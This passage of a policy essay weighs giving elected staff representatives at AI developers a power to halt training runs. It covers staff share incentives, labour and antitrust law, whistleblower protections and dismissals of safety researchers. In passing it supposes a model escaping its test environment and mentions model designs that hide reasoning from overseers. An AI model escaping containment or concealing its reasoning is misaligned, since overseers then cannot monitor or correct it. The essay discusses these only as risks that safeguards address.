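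In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these engineers. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House transportation committee. The committee published them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), its report after two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

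The survey records what the engineers felt, so it can't show that pressure changed any particular approval. Engineers who had felt pressure may also have been more willing to respond. Still, more than a third of respondents felt pressure even though they had legal authority and a regulator behind them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 found that a reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still affect the engineers' pay and furlough ranking.

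Boeing's engineers aren't elected. An elected representative would have colleagues to defend him, and his manager couldn't quietly replace him with somebody more agreeable. But he would also face pressure from those colleagues, which a Boeing engineer largely escapes.

A company could remove some of a representative's financial interest. When he takes office, it could exchange his shares for a broad investment fund of the same value and fix his future share awards in cash. He would then neither gain nor lose when a stop-work order moved the share price. The exchange might look like a reward if the price later fell, and it could complicate tax, but judges and ministers accept similar arrangements. It would not affect the shares owned by the staff who elect him.

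### What staff own

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff hold about $232 billion of its shares and options between them, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is about $44 million each at the offer price, but early employees have far more than recent ones. TRT Haber gives estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares:

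| Value of holding at $83 a share | Estimated number of staff |
|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 5,100, or 96% |
| Over $10 million | 2,800 |
| Over $100 million | 600 |

If Hill is right, the typical employee has a little over $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted only shares that people had already earned through service, and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't verify either estimate. According to the company's own figures, which are more reliable, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, including $73 billion on vested options, which staff could already exercise.

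Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. A representative who stopped an important run shortly before those results would do so while his colleagues still held most of their shares.

OpenAI's staff have had several chances to sell their shares. In a deal reported in August, the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026). By November investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion, although The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no confirmation from OpenAI. If the report is right, anyone who sold in August missed a 47% rise, so employees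 may keep more of their shares next time.

Shares give staff a much stronger interest in speed than in preventing harm to outsiders. Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. If a model ships on time and the share price rises by 5%, she gains $500,000. If the model instead does $1 billion of damage and the company pays for all of it, her portion of the loss is less than $7,000. A scandal could reduce the company's value by much more than the $1 billion, so she has some reason to worry about accidents that make the news. But her shares can't fall below zero, and once they are worthless, a larger catastrophe costs her nothing more as a shareholder.

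Wealth can also make people braver, because somebody who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to lose her job. Most voters won't be in that position. More than 80% of Anthropic's workforce has joined since the end of 2024, and recent hires generally have smaller holdings and have earned less of them. Hill's chief executive thinks the cost of giving up shares definitely kept people from leaving Anthropic.

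According to thezvi, Anthropic's employees already hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours early employees because they have the most to pledge. Early employees may be more cautious than their colleagues, since they have promised to give much of the money away, but they aren't a representative sample of the staff.

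### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered him a new AI research unit. By Monday Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and most of the staff had signed an open letter saying they might resign and join him there unless the directors brought him back and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and within five days of his dismissal Altman had agreed to return, with a mostly new board.

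The staff had money at stake that weekend. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The staff who signed the letter weren't choosing between money and safety. The board had given almost no explanation for removing Altman. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff believed the company would collapse if Altman didn't return, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Colleagues could also see who had signed, so the majority might have been smaller in a secret ballot.

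Even so, the episode suggests that staff may not back a representative against management. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost because the workforce sided with him. A representative who halted a popular project without explaining why could lose in the same way, and confidentiality might prevent an explanation.

### Whether staff would choose speed

A commenter on the forum post *Unions for AI safety?*, who had talked to a couple of people at AI companies, suspected that most researchers and engineers might want to move at least as fast as their leaders. These staff might enjoy working on the newest technology, want to change the world or own shares in the company. The commenter recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies such as OpenAI because Google was too cautious.

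The poster replied that staff needn't be more cautious than managers, as long as having to bargain with them makes the company more cautious. The poster also knew of no union that had made speeding up work its priority. That history is only mildly reassuring because, as the commenter answered, workers usually act on dangers to themselves, and much less often on problems such as air pollution that mainly affect others. Also, if worried researchers gather at one company, unions at other companies will have fewer of them.

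Staff have reasons for caution that their managers may discount. An engineer who signed off on the tests may be named in an investigator's report, while the executive who set the deadline can say he relied on her. Researchers also have reputations outside the company and may want to work in the field long after the current chief executive has left. About one in ten of Anthropic's staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement even though they owned shares in the company, but they gave up little by signing, and doing so didn't stop anyone's project.

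The design of the power matters more than the average opinion of staff. A stop-work notice can only halt work, so if staff elect someone who favours speed, he will never serve one, and the company will be about as safe as it was without him. The main danger is false reassurance, because managers could tell a regulator that the elected representative had seen the test results and raised no objection. A union with broad bargaining and lobbying powers is riskier, since it could use them to oppose regulation that threatened the value of its members' shares.

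That is also a reason not to put each stop to a vote. Staff should elect the representative by secret ballot and then let him apply criteria agreed in advance. They could still remove him, but if removal took effect only after the outside panel had ruled, they could not use it to quickly save a project they favour.

### Worker directors and investment

Managers may object that investors will avoid a company whose staff can interfere with its decisions. Economists call one version of this worry "hold-up". Once a company has paid for expensive equipment, workers with bargaining power can demand a larger share of the profits, so investors who foresee this put in less money.

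Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the idea in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees once had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform in August 1994 abolished the rule for companies founded after that date but kept it for older ones. Jäger and colleagues compared companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after, which should otherwise have been similar.

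The companies with worker directors invested no less than those without, and if anything built up more capital. Worker directors had no clear effect on wages or profitability. Jäger and colleagues suggest that regular contact between workers and owners may make it easier for them to agree on investment.

This is good evidence against the claim that worker representation in itself deters investment. It is weaker evidence about a stop-work power, because worker directors with a third of the seats can't block anything if the shareholders' directors vote together. The result also has mixed implications for safety, because an AI developer invests mainly in chips, and worker directors who encouraged it to buy more of them might speed up the work that frightens some of their colleagues.

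### When rivals keep going

If one company stops and its competitors don't, it loses part of its lead, and the dangerous work may happen somewhere else. How much this matters depends on how long the stop lasts. Around May 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated from published capability scores that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. A two-day stop would use up 1% to 3% of a lead that size, and a two-week stop 9% to 23%.

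The leading AI developers are close to one another. thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model this autumn, but would vouch for its lead only until OpenAI's next release. A manager with so short a lead could plausibly say that even a week matters. Frequent stops would also add up. If ten two-day stops in a year all delayed the same project, they would set it back nearly three weeks.

Competition between developers is a serious objection to a long pause at one company, but a fairly weak one to an occasional stop-work notice that gets a quick ruling. It is also weak when the danger is specific to one run. If a model at OpenAI has escaped its test environment, leaving it running is just as dangerous whether or not Anthropic keeps training.

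### A pledge across companies

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way for staff at several companies to stop work together. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading developer made the same promise. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal doesn't set *K* or *N*, and suggests a survey to find out what people would accept.

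A website would collect the signatures under real names but publish only running totals for unnamed companies, then reveal the names once every company had reached *N*. This addresses the fear of being the only one to stop, because nobody has to act until enough others will. Even if it failed, it could be useful, since the totals would show how many people were willing to give something up.

Requiring every company to take part makes the pledge fragile. The proposal lists seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had a 70% chance of reaching *N* (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of all seven reaching it would be about 8%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to 17%, but signatories might then refuse to stop while Chinese developers continued. Success at one company would probably encourage the others, so the real odds could be better.

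The proposal also has practical problems. The website would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal, there may be no risk-free way to do this. Foreign researchers on some American work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers could face trouble with their government as well as their employer. One commenter also doubted that a walkout would slow progress much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers.

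In a more modest version, representatives at several companies could publish the same criteria for serving a notice, such as a failure of monitoring, and each would apply them only to their own employer's work. No stop would depend on what happened elsewhere. A company that obeyed a notice would know that its rivals' representatives were using the same criteria, though it couldn't be sure they would act.

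### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which may rule out a joint promise by AI companies to slow down. Some advocates of organising AI staff argue that unions could make these deals instead, because negotiations between unions draw less scrutiny than negotiations between companies. They are partly right. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt while it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups". Later cases set the limits of this exemption.

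| Supreme Court case | What the union did | Was it exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| *Allen Bradley* (1945) | Joined New York electrical contractors and manufacturers in a scheme that kept out equipment made elsewhere | No |
| *Pennington* (1965) | Allegedly agreed with large coal companies to impose a wage scale that would drive out small ones | No, if proved |
| *Jewel Tea* (1965) | Got Chicago grocers to stop selling fresh meat after 6 p.m., so that butchers needn't work evenings | Yes |

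Suppose staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agree to strike if either company builds a model that is hard to monitor. Only workers are involved, which helps their case for the exemption. But the agreement concerns what the companies make, whereas the butchers' rule was closely tied to their hours. The staff could argue that such models endanger their jobs, and a court might or might not accept that argument. If executives quietly encouraged the agreement because they couldn't lawfully make it themselves, it would start to resemble *Allen Bradley*. The exemption is therefore strongest for agreements about pay and hours and weakest for those that would do most to slow AI.

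A September 2026 lawsuit shows how such a dispute might start. Four subscribers to AI services in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs say the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". They claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

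The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination, quoting its passage about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The defendants are the companies, not the employees who signed. The statement asked the government to act, and the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that competitors may lobby together even for rules that would reduce competition. But in *Pennington* the Court added that judges may still admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct. Staff who write to the government therefore probably face little legal risk themselves, but their statements could be used as evidence against their employer.

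Executives' signatures made the July statement more persuasive, but a pledge to stop work signed by the same people would look much more like an agreement between companies than one between workers.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. Congress may not help, since Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

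The plaintiffs' claims remain unproven, and even the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide by itself to slow down for safety reasons. A notice that halts one run, under an agreement between one employer and its own staff, stays within that limit. Representatives at different companies who published the same criteria would be closer to exceeding it, and those who promised one another to stop together would need good legal advice first.

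## Reprisals against staff and the protections against them

A representative who stops a training run still has to work for the managers whose project he delayed. His colleagues will watch how those managers treat him, and many already know what happened to Google staff who protested and OpenAI staff who worked closely with outsiders. In most of these cases, the company says it had another reason for acting, and people outside the company can't easily tell who is right.

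### Dismissals at Google

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more over the following days. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50. HR NEWS found that Google had confirmed the extra dismissals but not their number. Two years later The National gave the figure as 28, which seems to count only the first round, while Lovely gives 50, which relies on the campaigners' count.

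Google said the protesters had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened, and that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in the disruption. Some of the workers replied many of them had never entered the occupied offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that month, but no outcome is publicly known.

The workers' legal position was difficult. American law protects employees who act together, but that protection may not cover a protest about a customer, because it has little to do with the employees' own jobs. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), employers have generally been free to dismiss workers who seize company premises. A representative who served a notice under an agreement with the company would have a much better case, because management had accepted the procedure.

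The dismissals also drew attention to the Nimbus contract. Sofia Liguori, then an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told Democracy Now! that she first learned about the contract because of the dismissals. She later joined the company's union drive and resigned in October 2026.

Google and its staff have also disagreed about whether a dismissal took place. In late 2020 a manager demanded that Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, retract a paper criticising a technology used in Google's search engine. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Fortune (2021) reported that Google fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell the following February and reduced the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, a manager in the same research unit, who later left. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules on conduct and security. Bengio's farewell email didn't mention the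 dispute, so it isn't clear why he left.

### Exit agreements and lifetime gags

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Losing vested equity is more like losing past wages than missing a bonus. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

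After Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, departing employees could not have known that it wouldn't.

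In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support open criticism;
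- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could control companies with strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

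A similar restriction came to light at DeepMind on 21 October 2026, when Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her from ever criticising Google. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids employers to punish. He also said he had formally raised the problem in September and nothing had changed. Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

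On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also said that new hires' contracts no longer restrict criticism of the company after employment. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, existing contracts haven't changed, and new hires still can't disparage the company while they work there. Google says staff can raise concerns through internal channels and that its policies prevent retaliation.

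British law already makes the clause void where it would prevent a protected disclosure. But an engineer who wants to speak publicly must judge whether her statement qualifies, and she may breach her contract if she is wrong. One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. It might instead be boilerplate that nobody had reviewed for years, in which case Google could easily delete it from the old contracts too.

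### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The most relevant case for a future representative is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni had campaigned inside the company against model designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed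 the three a week later.

The two sides disagree about almost everything that followed:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond work with an outside group | The stated reasons were a pretext, and they had put safety before the company's short-term interests |
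| Did they leak secrets? | It found a "significant breach of trust" but hasn't published details | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| What about the messages? | Staff weren't allowed to use Signal for this, but that wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security precaution |
| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | The access itself wasn't the problem | She had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

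Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a note in which OpenAI's research leaders say the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The fired researchers say they never received a written explanation. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the accusations now seem false and that OpenAI probably punished people who happened to be near the leak, but he offers no conclusive evidence.

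Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It had a real leak to investigate, and even an honest investigation might have started with the staff who spoke most to outsiders. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its first four embedded assessors. However, OpenAI has not told the public what information it says the researchers mishandled, and the researchers say it has not told them either, so nobody outside the company can check its claim.

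Colleagues may be frightened in either case. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, and that Wang wrote on X that anybody who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

OpenAI had given similar reasons for earlier firings. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that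 her objections played no part in the firing.

An elected representative would be especially vulnerable to accusations of leaking, because he would collect sensitive information from many teams and discuss it with experts outside the company. His agreement would need to list whom he may talk to, about what and on which app. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful model, because staff are told to share information with METR except in named categories, such as model architectures.

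### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws differ a great deal in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| Law | Who has protection | Subjects | Channels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and similar employees who can investigate or correct the problem | Court orders, and legal fees for an employee who wins |
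| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer or a regulator, and others on stricter conditions | Compensation without a cap, and sometimes pay until the hearing |
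| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 addresses the "Right to Warn" complaint most directly, because it covers dangers that break no law. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects relatively few people. An engineer who reads the training logs may qualify if her job includes watching for dangerous behaviour, but a colleague who notices the same thing by chance may not. Another California law protects all employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

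An elected representative would probably become a covered employee under SB 53 if the company's safety framework made the representative responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. If the framework also let the representative investigate those incidents, an engineer's report to the representative could be protected too. A company could therefore strengthen its staff's legal position by writing these duties into the representative's job description.

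SB 53 wouldn't have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account is entirely right, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, but staff who distrust management have to go to the state or federal government, rather than an outside safety group, to be protected.

The EU whistleblower directive protects many more people. Staff can report to a public authority without telling the company first. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The directive's preamble says that employee representatives who advise a whistleblower should have protection too. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act, not every danger, but the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce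 systemic risks, so an engineer whose company ignored such a risk could plausibly report a breach.

British law can protect a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest. This test would cover many AI dangers, although it doesn't mention AI. A worker can tell her employer fairly freely, but has to meet much stricter conditions to be protected if she goes to a newspaper.

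The United States has no federal law designed for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect them to investigate AI companies vigorously but say the shape of any legislation is unclear.

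American protections for public-company staff who report fraud against shareholders have probably also covered Anthropic's employees since its listing in November. They could matter if the company told investors about a safeguard it had secretly switched off. They wouldn't help an engineer whose company had described the danger honestly and gone ahead anyway.

### Reporting a danger and stopping the work

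The four laws in the table protect people who pass on information, but none clearly protects an engineer who stops a training run, even if the evidence for stopping it would also justify reporting it.

A British case shows how an employer can discipline a worker for conduct connected to a disclosure rather than for the disclosure itself. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure broke into it to prove the point, then told the head teacher. The school gave him a formal warning and he resigned. The Court of Appeal held that the law protected what he had disclosed but not the break-in, and that the school had disciplined him for the break-in.

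An AI developer could likewise argue that it welcomed the engineer's report but dismissed her for shutting down an expensive job without permission. In Britain she could also rely on the separate protection for people who take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger, but most whistleblower laws contain no similar protection.

A representative's notice combines a report with an order to stop. The report might have legal protection, but the company could say that it was punishing him for the order. The agreement that creates the stop-work power therefore has to protect the representative for giving the order, even if it turns out to be mistaken, provided he gave it honestly.

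### How the law protects representatives

Under German law, an employer can't dismiss a works councillor with ordinary notice during the term of office or for a year afterwards, except in cases such as the closure of the workplace. The employer needs the works council's consent to dismiss a councillor for serious misconduct. If the council refuses, the employer can dismiss the councillor only after a labour court approves. Candidates and the people who call an election also have some protection, though for less time.

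Australian safety representatives have weaker protection because an employer can dismiss them before having to justify it. The model safety act makes it an offence to dismiss, demote or otherwise disadvantage someone mainly for being a representative or using a representative's powers. Once the basic facts are established, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. A court can order the employer to pay compensation or reinstate the representative.

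If Korbak had been a German works councillor, OpenAI would have had to give his fellow councillors or a judge specific reasons before dismissing him. Doing so might have vindicated the company, if its evidence is as strong as it says. Most American employees have no equivalent right, because in nearly every state an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

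A drawback of the German rule is that a representative who really is leaking secrets would stay employed while the case continued. A developer could suspend his access to sensitive systems in the meantime, but then a false accusation would be enough to stop him from doing his job. An elected substitute should therefore take over his powers on the same day, so that management would gain little from accusing him.

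An American developer could adopt such protection by contract, agreeing not to dismiss a representative during his term or the following year without the consent of the outside panel that rules on stop-work notices. If the developer broke the agreement, all his unvested shares would vest immediately. For people with millions of dollars in unvested shares, this might matter more than a year's salary.

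### Whether the protections work

People are more likely to report problems at work when losing their jobs would hurt them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that increases in American states' unemployment benefits led more employees to complain to the federal safety regulator about their workplaces. Higher benefits reduce the financial harm of dismissal without making it less likely, so the study supports financial protection even where a company can't be prevented from retaliating.

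Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would make little difference to an AI engineer. Suppose she would lose $4 million in unvested shares if the company dismissed her, and would have a one-in-four chance of proving retaliation. She would need $16 million in compensation to break even on average. A law that only replaces what she lost would leave her $3 million worse off on average, before legal fees. These figures are invented, but they show why a protection that is hard to enforce can deter little retaliation, and why automatic vesting would be worth more to her than a right to sue.

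Whistleblowers have reason to expect retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower claimed to have been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the risk for somebody who raises a minor concern internally, because it relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and the sample included only frauds that became public.

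Staying anonymous is also difficult, even at large companies where staff do not all know one another. Alexander reports that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it may read it repeatedly. He also warns that a person who complains internally and later takes the complaint outside the company is easy to identify. Companies and regulators generally want staff to raise concerns internally first, so an employee who does so gives up some anonymity. If she could take her concern to a representative, he could raise it in his own name.

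Legal protection for representatives doesn't always work either. Martin Behrens and Heiner Dribbusch surveyed German union officials several times during the 2010s. The officials reported that employers had obstructed roughly one in six attempts to elect a first works council, most often by intimidating candidates. Obstructing a works council election is punishable in Germany by up to a year in prison, but convictions are rare.

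Union officials hear mostly about elections that involve their union, and never about staff who were too frightened to contact it, so the true share could be higher or lower. Obstruction was particularly common at medium-sized companies run by their owners. A founder-led AI laboratory with 60 or 100 staff would fit this description fairly well.

### Whether researchers are too scarce to dismiss

Alexander thinks AI researchers hardly need legal protection. He argues that good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that firing dozens of them for striking would make national news and be a public relations disaster. Companies do want more of them. Research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022, according to figures from the research firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026).

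But his argument is much stronger for a group than for one person. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October even though they worked on some of the industry's most publicly visible safety problems, and the story made national news. The company could evidently withstand losing three people, but it couldn't have withstood losing almost its whole staff in November 2023. A representative would normally serve a notice alone, so scarcity would protect him only if his colleagues were willing to leave with him.

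A company may also value some researchers more than others. Researchers who make models more capable bring in revenue, but some executives may see those who slow a release for safety reasons as a cost. Alexander's figures may therefore overstate how reluctant a company would be to lose the people most likely to stop a run.

Scarce skills help a dismissed engineer find another job, though not always quickly. DeepMind has used agreements that keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A representative hired by a rival the day after his dismissal is financially safe, but the new job doesn't restore his power at the old company, and the run he wanted to stop can continue.

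Google's staff seem to have lost leverage since 2018, when their protests helped end the company's work on Project Maven. In spring 2026, more than 600 of them asked Google not to offer its AI for classified military work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. Google signed it anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. Rivals had agreed to similar terms, so refusing would have put Google at a greater disadvantage than in 2018. People with the staff's skills were at least as scarce as before, but the staff hadn't threatened to leave together.

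Lovely thinks this leverage is near its peak, because AI companies are trying to automate the research that makes their staff valuable. He expects full automation later than some in the industry do, but AI agents at Anthropic already work many times the hours of the research staff who direct them. For a while this could make the remaining people more valuable, since each would direct more work. But once agents can direct the work too, a company could dismiss a dozen researchers without slowing down much.

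The best time to negotiate protection for representatives is before AI systems make researchers easy to replace. Representatives who relied only on being hard to replace would lose their protection just as AI systems took over more of the work they were supposed to watch. A contract that requires an outside panel to approve a dismissal would still bind the company at that point.
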